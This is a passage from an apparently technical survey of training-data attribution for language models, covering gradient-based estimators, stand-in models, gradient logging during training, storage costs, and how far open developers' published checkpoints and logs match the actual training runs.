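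*WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in its training mixture. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, where 1 is the whole mixture. Such an estimate could show that a model probably trained on a lot of one kind of text, but not which examples it saw.

### A reinforcement-learning log with hashes instead of text

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own responses, or rollouts, and a reward determines which ones it should produce more often. Nautiyal planted a known behaviour in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used software called BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution could find the rollouts that taught the behaviour.

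The model was trained to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". It first trained on ten written examples, then on 1,000 steps of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt, four in this case, and compares each response's reward with the group's average. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. Correct attribution should identify the responses that got the bonus.

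There is good evidence that the rewarded rollouts caused the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus lasted throughout training, Nautiyal removed these rollouts and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing.

Nautiyal tested several estimators, including TracInCP, a version of it that ignores gradient size, and a simplified TRAK. A control ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without using the behaviour. The table shows what share of the n highest-ranked rollouts had received the bonus, where n is the total number of rollouts that received it.

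| Rollouts compared | Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | TracInCP without gradient length | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| All | Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| All | Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Early steps with a non-zero gradient | TracInCP without gradient length | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Early steps with a non-zero gradient | Random ranking | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.443 |

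In the first row, attribution does more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size does about as well without any information about the behaviour. This is because, in GRPO, a group contributes nothing to the update if all four responses to a prompt get the same reward, since none is better than the group's average. The bonus made rewards differ, so it produced non-zero gradients in the steps where it applied. The estimators found the steps that trained the model, but among those steps they did no better than a random ranking.

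They could hardly have done better, because Nautiyal had computed only one gradient per step, so all the rollouts in a step got the same score, whether or not they contained QZXBT. Scoring rollouts separately requires a gradient for each one, which requires its text. The training logs held only hashes of the texts, which can confirm a text someone already has but can't be used to recover it.

Nautiyal instead generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether their gradients distinguished those with QZXBT from those without. Because these responses had never been part of training, even a perfect result would not have identified which of the original rollouts were responsible for the model's behaviour.

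Between 82% and 93% of the new responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model gave to a response separated those with QZXBT from those without it at least as well as any gradient score did. Nautiyal then corrected for this and measured how often each method ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When Nautiyal generated another set of responses from the seed-1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run, or even a single set of responses, could have supported either conclusion.

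The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone consistently pointed in a similar direction to a target gradient taken from real responses, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. In a whole response, the other tokens probably mask this signal, much as irrelevant tokens diluted document scores in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The trigger was a single made-up word, though, and a behaviour spread over a whole response may leave no such signal.

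The hashes would have been more useful with an exact replay. The model generated the missing text itself, so the same state, prompts and random numbers would produce the same responses, and each could be checked against its hash. Web pages lost from a pretraining dataset can't be regenerated this way.

### Attribution through a stand-in model

An outsider may have the data but not the model. Zhang and colleagues define five such cases:

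1. The outsider knows the type of architecture and can query the model.
2. The outsider knows the type of architecture but cannot query the model.
3. The outsider can query the model but does not know its architecture.
4. The outsider has neither.
5. The outsider knows the full configuration but has no trained model, perhaps because training costs too much.

In the first four cases, the outsider trains a stand-in on the same data and computes attribution scores from that. Zhang and colleagues did this with TRAK for three target models: an image classifier that tells cats from dogs, a music generator, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. To check the scores, they retrained the target model on 50 random subsets and computed the LDS. The table compares how well the stand-in's scores and the target's own scores predict the results of retraining. It doesn't show whether both sets of scores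 pick the same examples, because the study didn't compare them one by one.

| Target | Stand-in | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1 | 0.46 |
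| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | Very small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is feasible when the outsider knows the type of architecture, and that a close match in structure matters more than size. The second conclusion has good support. DistilGPT2 did almost as well as GPT-2 itself, and TinyResNet kept about two thirds of the score with 1.5% of the parameters. The first is too optimistic, because an outsider who knows only that the target is "a ResNet" can't tell which stand-in is close enough. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9 but did worse than a plain convolutional network, and adding three layers to the Music Transformer lowered the score by over a third.

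Querying the target helped surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues trained some stand-ins to match both the correct answers and the target's outputs. This made the stand-ins' outputs more like the target's, but the LDS changed by no more than 0.03. Attribution depends on gradients, which can be quite different even when two models give similar answers.

In the fifth case, the scores were computed without any training on the data in question. Scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. This is useful for choosing data, because it saves a training run. It also shows that these scores depend little on the target model's history. GPT-2 before fine-tuning contains no trace of the fine-tuning run, so its scores must reflect which examples tend to matter to models of this kind. The same is true of scores from any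 stand-in model, which shares the target's data but not its path through training.

### Further training as a standard

With only the final model and its training data, there is no trajectory to follow. Wei and colleagues argue that attribution should then measure something else: how sensitive the model is to an example now, rather than how much the example contributed during training. Their standard is further training. One continues training the final model on all the data, does the same without the example, and compares the results:

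$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\left[L(q,\theta^{+}_{-i})-L(q,\theta^{+})\right]$$

Here $\theta^{+}$ stands for the parameters after further training on all the examples, $\theta^{+}_{-i}$ for the parameters after further training without example $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random orders of the data.

The adjustment subtracts the second loss because further training changes any network that hasn't converged. In the earlier model with two identical examples, training stopped at θ = 3, where the query's loss is 0.5. One more pass without the original moves θ to 3.5 and lowers the loss to 0.125, so leaving the example out seems to help. But a pass with both examples lowers it to 0.031. The adjusted score is 0.125 − 0.031 = 0.094, which correctly shows that the example is useful.

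The averaging accounts for the order of the data, which can affect the result more than a single example does. Wei and colleagues used 100 orders for each example they left out, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. In their main experiments, they subtracted the average result over all the runs that left out an example, instead of the result of training on everything, because subtracting the latter left a bias in some datasets.

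This standard is expensive. For BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, further training to test 50 examples took about 1,000 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts and showed that several existing methods already approximate it. Suppose further training is short. One can then replace the training loss near the final parameters with a straight line and add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving far. Leaving out the example changes the best step by its gradient divided by λ, which gives the score

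$$\hat a_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_T)$$

This is TracInCP with the final model as its only checkpoint. Including the curvature replaces 1/λ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and gives the damped influence function. EK-FAC, TRAK with a single model, and DataInf, an influence method that needs less computation, approximate the curvature in different ways. The derivation doesn't assume that training converged, but if it didn't, the curvature version has an extra term that existing methods leave out.

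Wei and colleagues compared the results of eight methods with those of further training on four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 images and a set of film-review sentences. On some datasets, the plain dot product of gradients agreed well with very short further training, but the agreement faded as training went on. Influence functions stayed in agreement for longer but never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best. DataInf behaved almost exactly like the dot product, even though it is supposed to use curvature. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not count as similar to further training at all on images and text. So even for the easier question about sensitivity, there is no reliable shortcut for the models people most want to examine.

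### Does sensitivity say what shaped the model?

Wei and colleagues see no way to "go back in time" from a final model, and they don't claim that the model's sensitivity to a training example shows how much that example contributed to it. But sensitivity and contribution are both reported as ranked lists of training examples, so a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

Further training without an example gives the same model as retraining without it in one case, when the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. The path training takes to that point then doesn't affect the result.

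Neural networks are different, as the earlier model with two low points shows. In that model, θ ended at 1 with one particular example and at −1 without it. If further training starts from 1 without that example, the other batches keep θ at 1. The sensitivity to the example is therefore close to zero, even though the example determined where the model ended up.

Saturation causes the same kind of error in ordinary training. Once a model has learned a fact well, the documents that taught it have tiny gradients, and leaving them out of a short further training run barely changes the model. The documents that did the most to teach a behaviour may then have the lowest sensitivity. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which a reviewer raised.

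The opposite error is also possible, because high sensitivity isn't evidence that a document was in the training data. Wei and colleagues note that one can apply further training to examples the model has never seen, and a new document can produce a large change. More generally, the calculation uses only the final parameters and a dataset. If two runs reached the same parameters by different routes, any refinement of the method would still give every example the same sensitivity in both, whatever its effect on each run.

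Experiments support this. On two small regression tasks, Wei and colleagues compared the gradient-based scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. Retraining noise may partly explain this result, because influence functions from a single final model had some success when Bae and colleagues removed half the training data at a time. Scores from a final model can therefore provide some information about the average effect across many runs, but they don't show how this particular model came about.

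Sensitivity is the right measure for someone who plans to continue training and wants to know which examples will change the model. It can also help find wrong labels. When Wei and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels among the examples they tested, the scores separated wrong labels from right ones almost perfectly for the film reviews (0.995, where 0.5 is chance), but much less well for two of the tables (0.76 and 0.63). Sensitivity is closest to the historical effect for examples from the last few updates, because little training came after them. Identifying those examples requires the batch order, which someone with only the final model doesn't have.

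A final model keeps some traces of its training history. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn and found a direction in its activations along which the datasets were arranged in training order. The order was still visible after 30 more epochs on a mix of data from the different stages. This could help show which of several known datasets a model saw most recently, but it orders whole training stages and doesn't measure how any single example affected the model.

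## Can the needed information be saved while training runs?

Training briefly produces much of the information these methods try to reconstruct. At every update, the program computes a gradient for each example in the batch, which describes how that example would move the parameters. It then adds the gradients together and discards the separate ones. A developer who plans for attribution can save them instead. AA-Score already relies on similar records, using gradients and optimizer states logged during the run.

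Saving every gradient in full would take too much storage. One example's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters, the gradients of a million examples would fill 4 petabytes. A developer therefore has to save a short summary of each gradient, called a sketch, or compute a score from the gradient immediately and save only the score.

### How to shorten a gradient

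Attribution mostly uses gradients to compute dot products, and a random projection roughly preserves these while reducing each gradient to fewer numbers. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. A simple projection multiplies each position by a random sign, the same for both gradients, and adds up the entries. If the two signs are equal, the sums are 4 and 1 (or −4 and −1), and their product is 4. If the signs differ, the product is 6. Both cases are equally likely, so the average product is 5, the same as the original dot product.

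A sketch repeats this with k sets of signs and averages the k products. The typical error is about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths, however many parameters the model has. With k = 4,096, the error is about 1.6% of that product. At four bytes per number, each sketch takes 16 kilobytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the full gradient, and a million sketches take 16 gigabytes.

The 1.6% error is a share of the product of the two gradients' lengths, not of their dot product, so it can easily exceed the dot product when the gradients are almost perpendicular. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) calculates that with k = 4,096 the error very probably stays below 0.21 for all pairs among 100,000 examples, and concludes that rankings are reliable to within 21%. That conclusion is too strong. Two gradients of unit length score 1 on this scale only if they point the same way, and examples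 whose true values all lie near zero could still be ranked in the wrong order.

The program doesn't need to form the full gradient. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, one example's gradient depends on only two short vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $b$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying every entry of $a$ by every entry of $b$ gives the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the pair contains 8,192 numbers, while the gradient contains 16.8 million. A text example needs one pair per token, so beyond 2,048 tokens the full gradient takes less space than the pairs.

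### Four designs

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which scores examples during training. Wang and colleagues, largely the same team, also developed DVEmb (data value embedding), a fast form of SGD-influence. Traceprop logs gradients during fine-tuning, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of the same name that supports several attribution methods. Both date from September 2026.

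| Design | What it keeps | When the query must be known | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | One running score per example and query | Before training | The example's share of the fall in the query's loss |
| DVEmb | A projected gradient for every use of an example | Any time | The effect of removing that use, followed through later updates |
| Traceprop | Projected gradients and curvature statistics | Any time | An influence-function score, without later updates |
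| dattri-LLM | Full or shortened gradients, with Adam's averages if needed | Any time, unless it selects data during training | Depends on the chosen method |

### Scores computed on the spot

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among participants by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. In-Run Data Shapley applies it to single updates. The participants are the examples in the batch, and the joint result is the fall in the query's loss. With $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of the query and the example, $H_q$ for the curvature of the query's loss, and η for the learning rate divided by the batch size, the example's share is approximately

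$$\eta\, g_q^{\top} g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H_q \sum_{j\in\text{batch}} g_j$$

The first term is TracIn's score for that update. In the model with two identical examples, it gives 8 and 2. The second term subtracts 2 and 0.5, leaving the actual decreases in loss, 6 and 1.5. This correction is exact there because the loss is quadratic. On GPT-2, the first term alone generally predicted the loss change at an update to within 10%, and both terms together to within 4%.

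The program adds the query to the training batch so that it can compute the first term with little extra computation. For a linear layer, the dot product of the query's gradient and a training example's gradient is $(a_q \cdot a_z)(b_q \cdot b_z)$, and one backward pass supplies all four vectors. On an A100 GPU with enough memory, GPT-2 trained almost as fast with these scores as without them. The version with both terms took about twice as long. Storing the scores for a million examples and ten queries takes only 40 megabytes.

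However, the scores can't be adapted to a new question. To trace a worrying behaviour discovered after training, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints, which brings back the errors of TracInCP. The method suits a developer who wants to choose training data using fixed test questions. In one such test, about 16% of the texts in a sample of the Pile, a large public text collection, had negative scores. Training without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer updates.

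The formula assumes SGD, so its scores bore little relation to true contributions in one of Ding and colleagues' comparisons using Adam. Their version for Adam uses a linear approximation of the optimizer's scaling, so that the program can still compute the dot products without forming each example's gradient.

### Following the effect backwards

DVEmb estimates the effect of removing a training example. In the unrolling formula, the query appears only in the last dot product, so DVEmb calculates the rest for each training example and stores it as that example's embedding. A new query then requires one gradient at the final model and a dot product with each embedding.

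During training, the program saves a projected gradient for every example in every batch. Afterwards it works backwards from the last update with a matrix $M$, which starts at zero:

$$e_z=\eta_k\,(I-M_k)\,g_z,\qquad M_{k-1}=M_k+\sum_{z\in\text{batch }k} e_z\, g_z^{\top}$$

Here $e_z$ is the embedding, and $\eta_k$ again includes the division by the batch size. $M$ accumulates the effect of later batches on an earlier change. An example in the last batch keeps its full effect because no batches follow it. If many later examples have similar gradients, $M_k g_z$ is large and the embedding shrinks. Wang and colleagues describe an early text on quantum computing, which matters less if later texts cover the same material.

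The recurrence needs no saved parameters because it estimates each batch's curvature from products of the examples' own gradients. For the usual classification loss, the estimate is right on average if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if a model gives yes-or-no answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the squared gradient at its output is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The average is 0.09, which is the true curvature. With other losses, the estimate can be wrong. In the two-copy model, the copy's squared gradient is 4 but the curvature is 1, so DVEmb would estimate that removing the original shifts θ by +2, when the true shift is −1.

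For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, the stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes, about as much as 35 resumable checkpoints of that model. One GPU computed embeddings for 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an influence-function method that must recompute every example's gradient at the final model. This comparison leaves out any slowdown of training from saving the gradients. Wang and colleagues argue that writing to disk in the background avoids that slowdown.

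On a small network trained on handwritten digits with SGD, DVEmb's scores had a high rank correlation with the results of retraining. DVEmb was much less accurate in the AdamW tests by Deng and colleagues.

The embeddings also indicate when data matter during training. In the Pythia run, after adjustment for the learning rate, examples had large effects on the final model in a very short opening phase, small effects for a long stretch afterwards, and growing effects towards the end. Because the scores come from an SGD formula, this pattern needs outside support. It gets some from a separate experiment, in which choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them carefully throughout.

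### Logging at the scale of billions of parameters

Of these designs, Traceprop has the best measurements of overhead. It works with LoRA fine-tuning, projects the vectors $a$ and $b$ separately, and combines them into a sketch for each layer. It also adds up small matrices built from the same projected vectors and later uses the result as an estimate of curvature. Nautiyal compared Traceprop with the fastest setting of LogIX, the software that implements LoGRA.

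| Model | Number format | Slowdown with Traceprop | Slowdown with LogIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 32-bit | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16-bit | 11.3% | 27.0% |

Nautiyal looked for the reason the overhead grows with the model but didn't find it. The number format also changed between the two rows, so they don't establish a trend. A lighter version logs only the last block of layers and skips the curvature. It slowed four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by about 1% or less and stored 2 kilobytes per example.

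The evidence on accuracy comes from much smaller models. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX had 0.639. On Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, both scored about 0.07, too close to the noise to tell them apart. In a single GPT-2 run, gradients saved during training had an LDS of 0.17 and gradients computed afterwards from the final model had 0.10, a difference within the noise. Saving gradients during training is therefore probably no less accurate than computing them afterwards, but nobody has shown that the scores are accurate for the larger models on which Nautiyal measured the overhead.

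### Why Adam's scaling can't wait

Adam's scaling has to be applied before the gradient is projected, because Adam divides each entry by a different number and a projection mixes the entries. Suppose a projection stores only the sum of the entries. The gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) are then both stored as 4. If Adam divides the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.1, the scaled gradients are (3, 10) and (1, 30), which sum to 13 and 31. The stored 4 isn't enough to determine which sum is correct. A real projection stores more numbers, but still far fewer than the model has parameters, so it has the same problem.

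Applying Adam's rule to an update also requires the running averages from that update, which a final checkpoint doesn't contain. dattri-LLM can therefore apply the rule during the training step, before it shortens or stores anything.

This is also why AdamW-influence uses a random selection of the gradient's entries, which Deng and colleagues call a mask, instead of a projection. Each selected entry still belongs to a known parameter, so someone can apply the scaling later if the program also saves Adam's averages for those parameters. The drawback is that a mask keeps no information about the parameters outside it, while a projection keeps a little about all of them. Each update in AdamW-influence also takes about three times as much computation as in DVEmb.

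Liu and colleagues tested how much the masks reduce accuracy. They trained three language models further on 512 short blocks of text, then removed 50 of the blocks one at a time and repeated the training each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of these removals, with the time for scoring 64 queries in brackets.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
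|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, ten masks of 512 entries per layer | 0.68 (10 s) | 0.53 (51 s) | 0.44 (73 s) |
| AdamW-influence, ten masks of 8,192 entries per layer | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, all entries | 0.85 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |

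dattri-LLM collected gradients from OLMo-3-7B's ordinary training program without changing it. It labels each record with the update and a hash of the example, so the archive also preserves the order of the data. These are the best results so far for logged gradients on a model of that size, but each run had only 16 updates, and unrolling is most accurate over short stretches of training.

Liu and colleagues don't report the overhead of logging alone. The closest figure comes from a test in which dattri-LLM also scored each batch and dropped half of it. In that test, a training step of Llama 3.2-1B took 146 milliseconds instead of 89.

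### What a sketch leaves out

A sketch covers only the layers that the program logged, so an archive of attention layers can't show that a behaviour depends on the embedding layer. Similarly, if the archive holds a single vector summed over a document's tokens, nobody can later switch the loss from cross-entropy to the log-odds that raised recall in the tests with invented facts.

Mistakes in the logging code are permanent too, and they can be hard to notice. While timing LogIX, Nautiyal found that one of its functions froze parameters outside the logged layers and that another silently called it again. The model then did less training work than the one without logging, which made LogIX look faster than it was. A fault like this can alter the training run as well as the log. Batch normalization causes a different problem. It mixes information between the examples in a batch, so the vectors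 $a$ and $b$ no longer give one example's gradient. Before a long run, a developer should compare some logged gradients with gradients computed one example at a time, as Nautiyal did.

In-Run Data Shapley's totals don't include how later batches changed an example's effect, and nobody can add that information to the scores afterwards. DVEmb can calculate these changes, but only if the archive covers every later batch. A developer therefore can't save space by skipping the long middle phase of training, because even though examples in that phase have little influence, its batches still change the effects of earlier examples.

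Saving sketches of the training gradients doesn't remove the need for checkpoints either. TracIn still needs the query's gradient computed with the model's weights at every update, and DVEmb needs it computed with the final weights. Both methods must project the query's gradient in the same way as the training gradients, so if the projection's random seed is lost, the saved sketches can't be used for new queries.

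### Sketches or more checkpoints?

The table compares storage for a run of 100,000 updates with 1,000 examples per batch, on a model the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A resumable checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 18.5 gigabytes. The mask figures cover the 196 layers that Liu and colleagues tracked in their speed tests of this model, at four bytes per number.

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Sketches of 512 numbers per example | 0.2 terabytes |
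| Sketches of 4,096 numbers per example | 1.6 terabytes |
| 150 resumable checkpoints | 2.8 terabytes |
| A resumable checkpoint every 100 updates | 18.5 terabytes |
| Ten masks of 512 entries per layer, per example | 400 terabytes |
| The complete state at every update | 1,850 terabytes |
| Ten masks of 8,192 entries per layer, per example | 6,400 terabytes |

Short sketches take less space than a normal set of checkpoints, and their size needn't grow with the model. But at 8,192 entries per layer, the masks that gave better results with AdamW would take more than three times as much space as the complete history they are meant to replace. They are practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but for pretraining, saving checkpoints and recomputing the gradients when needed would take less space.

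Sketches need less computing time than checkpoints. Traceprop added 3% to 11% to the computing time of one training run, while replay from checkpoints takes at least one more run before the backward calculation begins. But checkpoints are more flexible. If the replay matches the original bit for bit, a developer can log different layers, use another loss or correct a fault in the logging code. Nobody can rebuild a checkpoint from sketches. While suitable hardware is still available, extra storage is therefore better used for resumable checkpoints, plus short sketches if queries will be frequent. Once the original chips or software are gone, an exact replay may no longer be possible, and the sketches are then the only record of the gradients the original run computed between checkpoints.

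## Who holds training records, and can anyone check that they are true?

Checkpoints, logs and sketches are useful only to someone who can get them and has reason to trust them. The developer normally holds all three. A few developers publish nearly everything they keep, but even their records don't always match what happened during training.

### What open developers publish

EleutherAI, a research group, set a precedent in 2023 by publishing the data order for its Pythia models along with their checkpoints. This let Nishida and colleagues sample the text each model was trained on between two checkpoints. A batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a gap of 1,000 updates covers about 2.1 billion tokens. At release, EleutherAI posted optimizer states only for the last update because of their size, which is enough to continue training but not to replay it.

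The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has published several families of models in the same way. Ai2's *OLMo*, the code repository for OLMo 2, offers checkpoints at least every 1,000 updates, along with the data files, settings, seeds and logs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say in *Olmo 3* that they released all intermediate checkpoints, the exact training data, the code and the logs for the next generation. These runs are so long that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses public Olmo 3 checkpoints up to update 1,413,814 in just the first of three stages. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest family, with 1,707 checkpoints from five small models.

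The most complete saved states come from *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to recover text from random noise, and ordinary next-word models on the same data. All 386 public states include the optimizer state and the position in the data.

| Release | Public checkpoints | Other public records |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 154 per run, mostly 1,000 updates apart | Data, code, and the data order for nearly all runs |
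| OLMo 2 | At least every 1,000 updates, according to Ai2 | Data, settings, seeds, code, logs |
| Olmo 3 | All intermediate checkpoints | Data, code, logs |
| Olmicro | 1,707 in total, mostly 1,000 updates apart | Data, code |
| SwaFlow | 386 in total, mostly about 4,800 updates apart | Optimizer states, data order, code |
| Open-1B | Every 100 updates | Data, code |

Other open releases have less frequent checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its major intermediate checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from every major training stage. Both developers also publish their code and details of their data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project because its analysis required relatively dense checkpoints.

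SwaFlow's states still lack the state of the random number generator that produced the noise. A resumed run uses the same text but adds different noise, so it can't reproduce the original updates. This gap doesn't affect the next-word models, which use no such noise. Up to 1.9 trillion tokens, Oba and colleagues also saved twice as many states as they released.

### What outsiders can do with a public record

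In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used Ai2's records to rerun the whole mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which took 23,852 updates on 50 billion tokens. They loaded the public checkpoint from just before that stage, including its optimizer state, and rebuilt the data order from the seed. Then they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents and audited the order and the replacements. They used Ai2's released model as the version trained without those documents.

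The documents came in 7,814 matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. In the main group, made up of documents the model had not seen before and now saw once, insertion raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token compared with the document left out. But scientific papers that neither run had used also became more likely, by 0.0421 per token, apparently because the rerun had trained on similar papers. Someone who compared only the two models would have wrongly attributed this increase to training on the unused papers themselves.

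The exact data order mattered little for recognising which documents the rerun had used. Banaei and colleagues compared the rerun's likelihoods with those of Ai2's model. A randomly chosen inserted document outscored one that was left out 76.7% of the time, where 50% is chance. Another Ai2 run, trained on the same data in a different order, gave 92% of that advantage over chance. However, detecting whether a document was in the training data is easier than determining how it changed a particular behaviour.

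Even the better comparison caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. But with 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that training had used the collection. So this public record was enough to measure the effect of a group of documents, but rarely to identify a single document that the model saw once.

### When the record and the run differ

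A published series of checkpoints may not lead to the published model. Ai2 trained the last stage of OLMo 2 7B three times with different data orders and averaged the resulting parameters. The 13B model is an average of four runs. In such cases the effect of removing an example is the average of its effects through all $M$ runs:

$$\Delta L(q)\approx\nabla L(q,\bar\theta)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}d^{(m)}$$

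Here $\bar\theta$ is the averaged model, and $d^{(m)}$ is the change in the end point of run $m$ when the example is removed. An attribution that follows only one run leaves out the other terms and uses the wrong query gradient. Suppose a query's right answer is 4 and two one-parameter runs end at 3 and 5. Both runs have a loss of 0.5, with gradients of −1 and 1 respectively, but their average has zero loss and zero gradient, so neither run alone can explain the released model's behaviour. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 released the end point of a single run, which makes that model a better subject for attribution.

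Checkpoints can also come from a different run than their name suggests. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* offers a checkpoint every 1,000 updates for the first 37,000 updates, but Ai2 made them after the original training. The new run began from the same parameters, but Ai2 warns in the model card that it isn't identical to the original. The original model's repository has checkpoints for only four of these updates: 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Anyone who fills the gaps with the new checkpoints computes gradients at states the released model never passed through. This may matter little for a study of broad trends, but it rules out an exact replay of the original run.

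A log can leave out interruptions. Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), the public log of a long pretraining run, lists a running time of 20 minutes. The recorded command is a script for combining logs, so the page apparently joins the logs of several runs. A joined log is enough for plotting the loss, but attribution also requires knowing where one run stopped and another took over. Ettinger and colleagues say that the pretraining time they report for Olmo 3 32B includes "all crash resumptions", and that the number of GPUs doubled from 512 to 1,024 after 9.5 days. Replaying that run would require knowing the exact update at which each resumption and the GPU change happened.

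Older projects show how much engineers may intervene during training. In its 2022 paper on the PaLM language model, Google reported about 20 sudden rises in the loss. Each time, engineers went back about 100 updates and skipped 200 to 500 batches. In total, about 4,000 to 10,000 batches in the planned order played no part in the final model. When the engineers trained on the same batches starting from an earlier checkpoint, the loss did not jump, so the text alone did not cause the rises. Meta's 2022 paper on OPT-175B reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months and changes to the learning rate during the run. Both companies disclosed these changes, but a file with only the planned settings would omit them.

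A dataset's name isn't a precise record either. The web part of Dolma 3 Mix, the corpus used to train Olmo 3 and SwaFlow, has some duplicated passages marked for removal, which Oba and colleagues left in when they trained SwaFlow. These passages make up 1.63% of the text but appear in 14.3% of the documents. Anyone who downloads the corpus and removes them gets different sequences from those SwaFlow's models were trained on. To prevent such mistakes, Oba and colleagues published the exact order of the training data and tools to check it. They traced 170 sequences from eight points in training to their source documents, and all of them matched what the models were trained on.

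Public training scripts can also differ from the originals. Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers* points users to public versions of its training scripts and to the original internal ones, which run only on Ai2's own system. The originals are better evidence of what Ai2 ran, even though outsiders can only read them.

Public records can also disappear. In February 2025, a GitHub user asked why the links to OLMo-7B's optimizer and trainer states, which Ai2 had published a year earlier, no longer worked (rahuln, 2025, *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*). An Ai2 employee replied that someone had deleted the files by mistake, and restored the first five checkpoints about two weeks later. Until then, outsiders couldn't resume the original run from those states.

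One test can find some of these errors with little compute and no training. If the log gives the loss at update 10,000, anyone with the checkpoint from just before that update can run the listed batch through the model and compare the result with the logged loss. The two should match almost exactly if the batch is right. Another batch may come close by chance, but is unlikely to do so at several checkpoints in a row. This test can detect a shifted data order, but it checks only the updates right after a saved checkpoint.

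### What closed developers and the law provide

Developers of open-weight models publish the final parameters but usually not the training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that the open models most researchers use for reinforcement learning don't come with their pretraining data. Outsiders also don't have the base model for Qwen3-32B, which is the version from before the later training stages.

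Some developers publish their training code but keep the training history private. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes between the public weights, the public training code and the "internal evidence", which consists of saved logs, checkpoints and session records. These records give a more detailed account than the code of how the developers produced the model, and attribution depends mostly on them.

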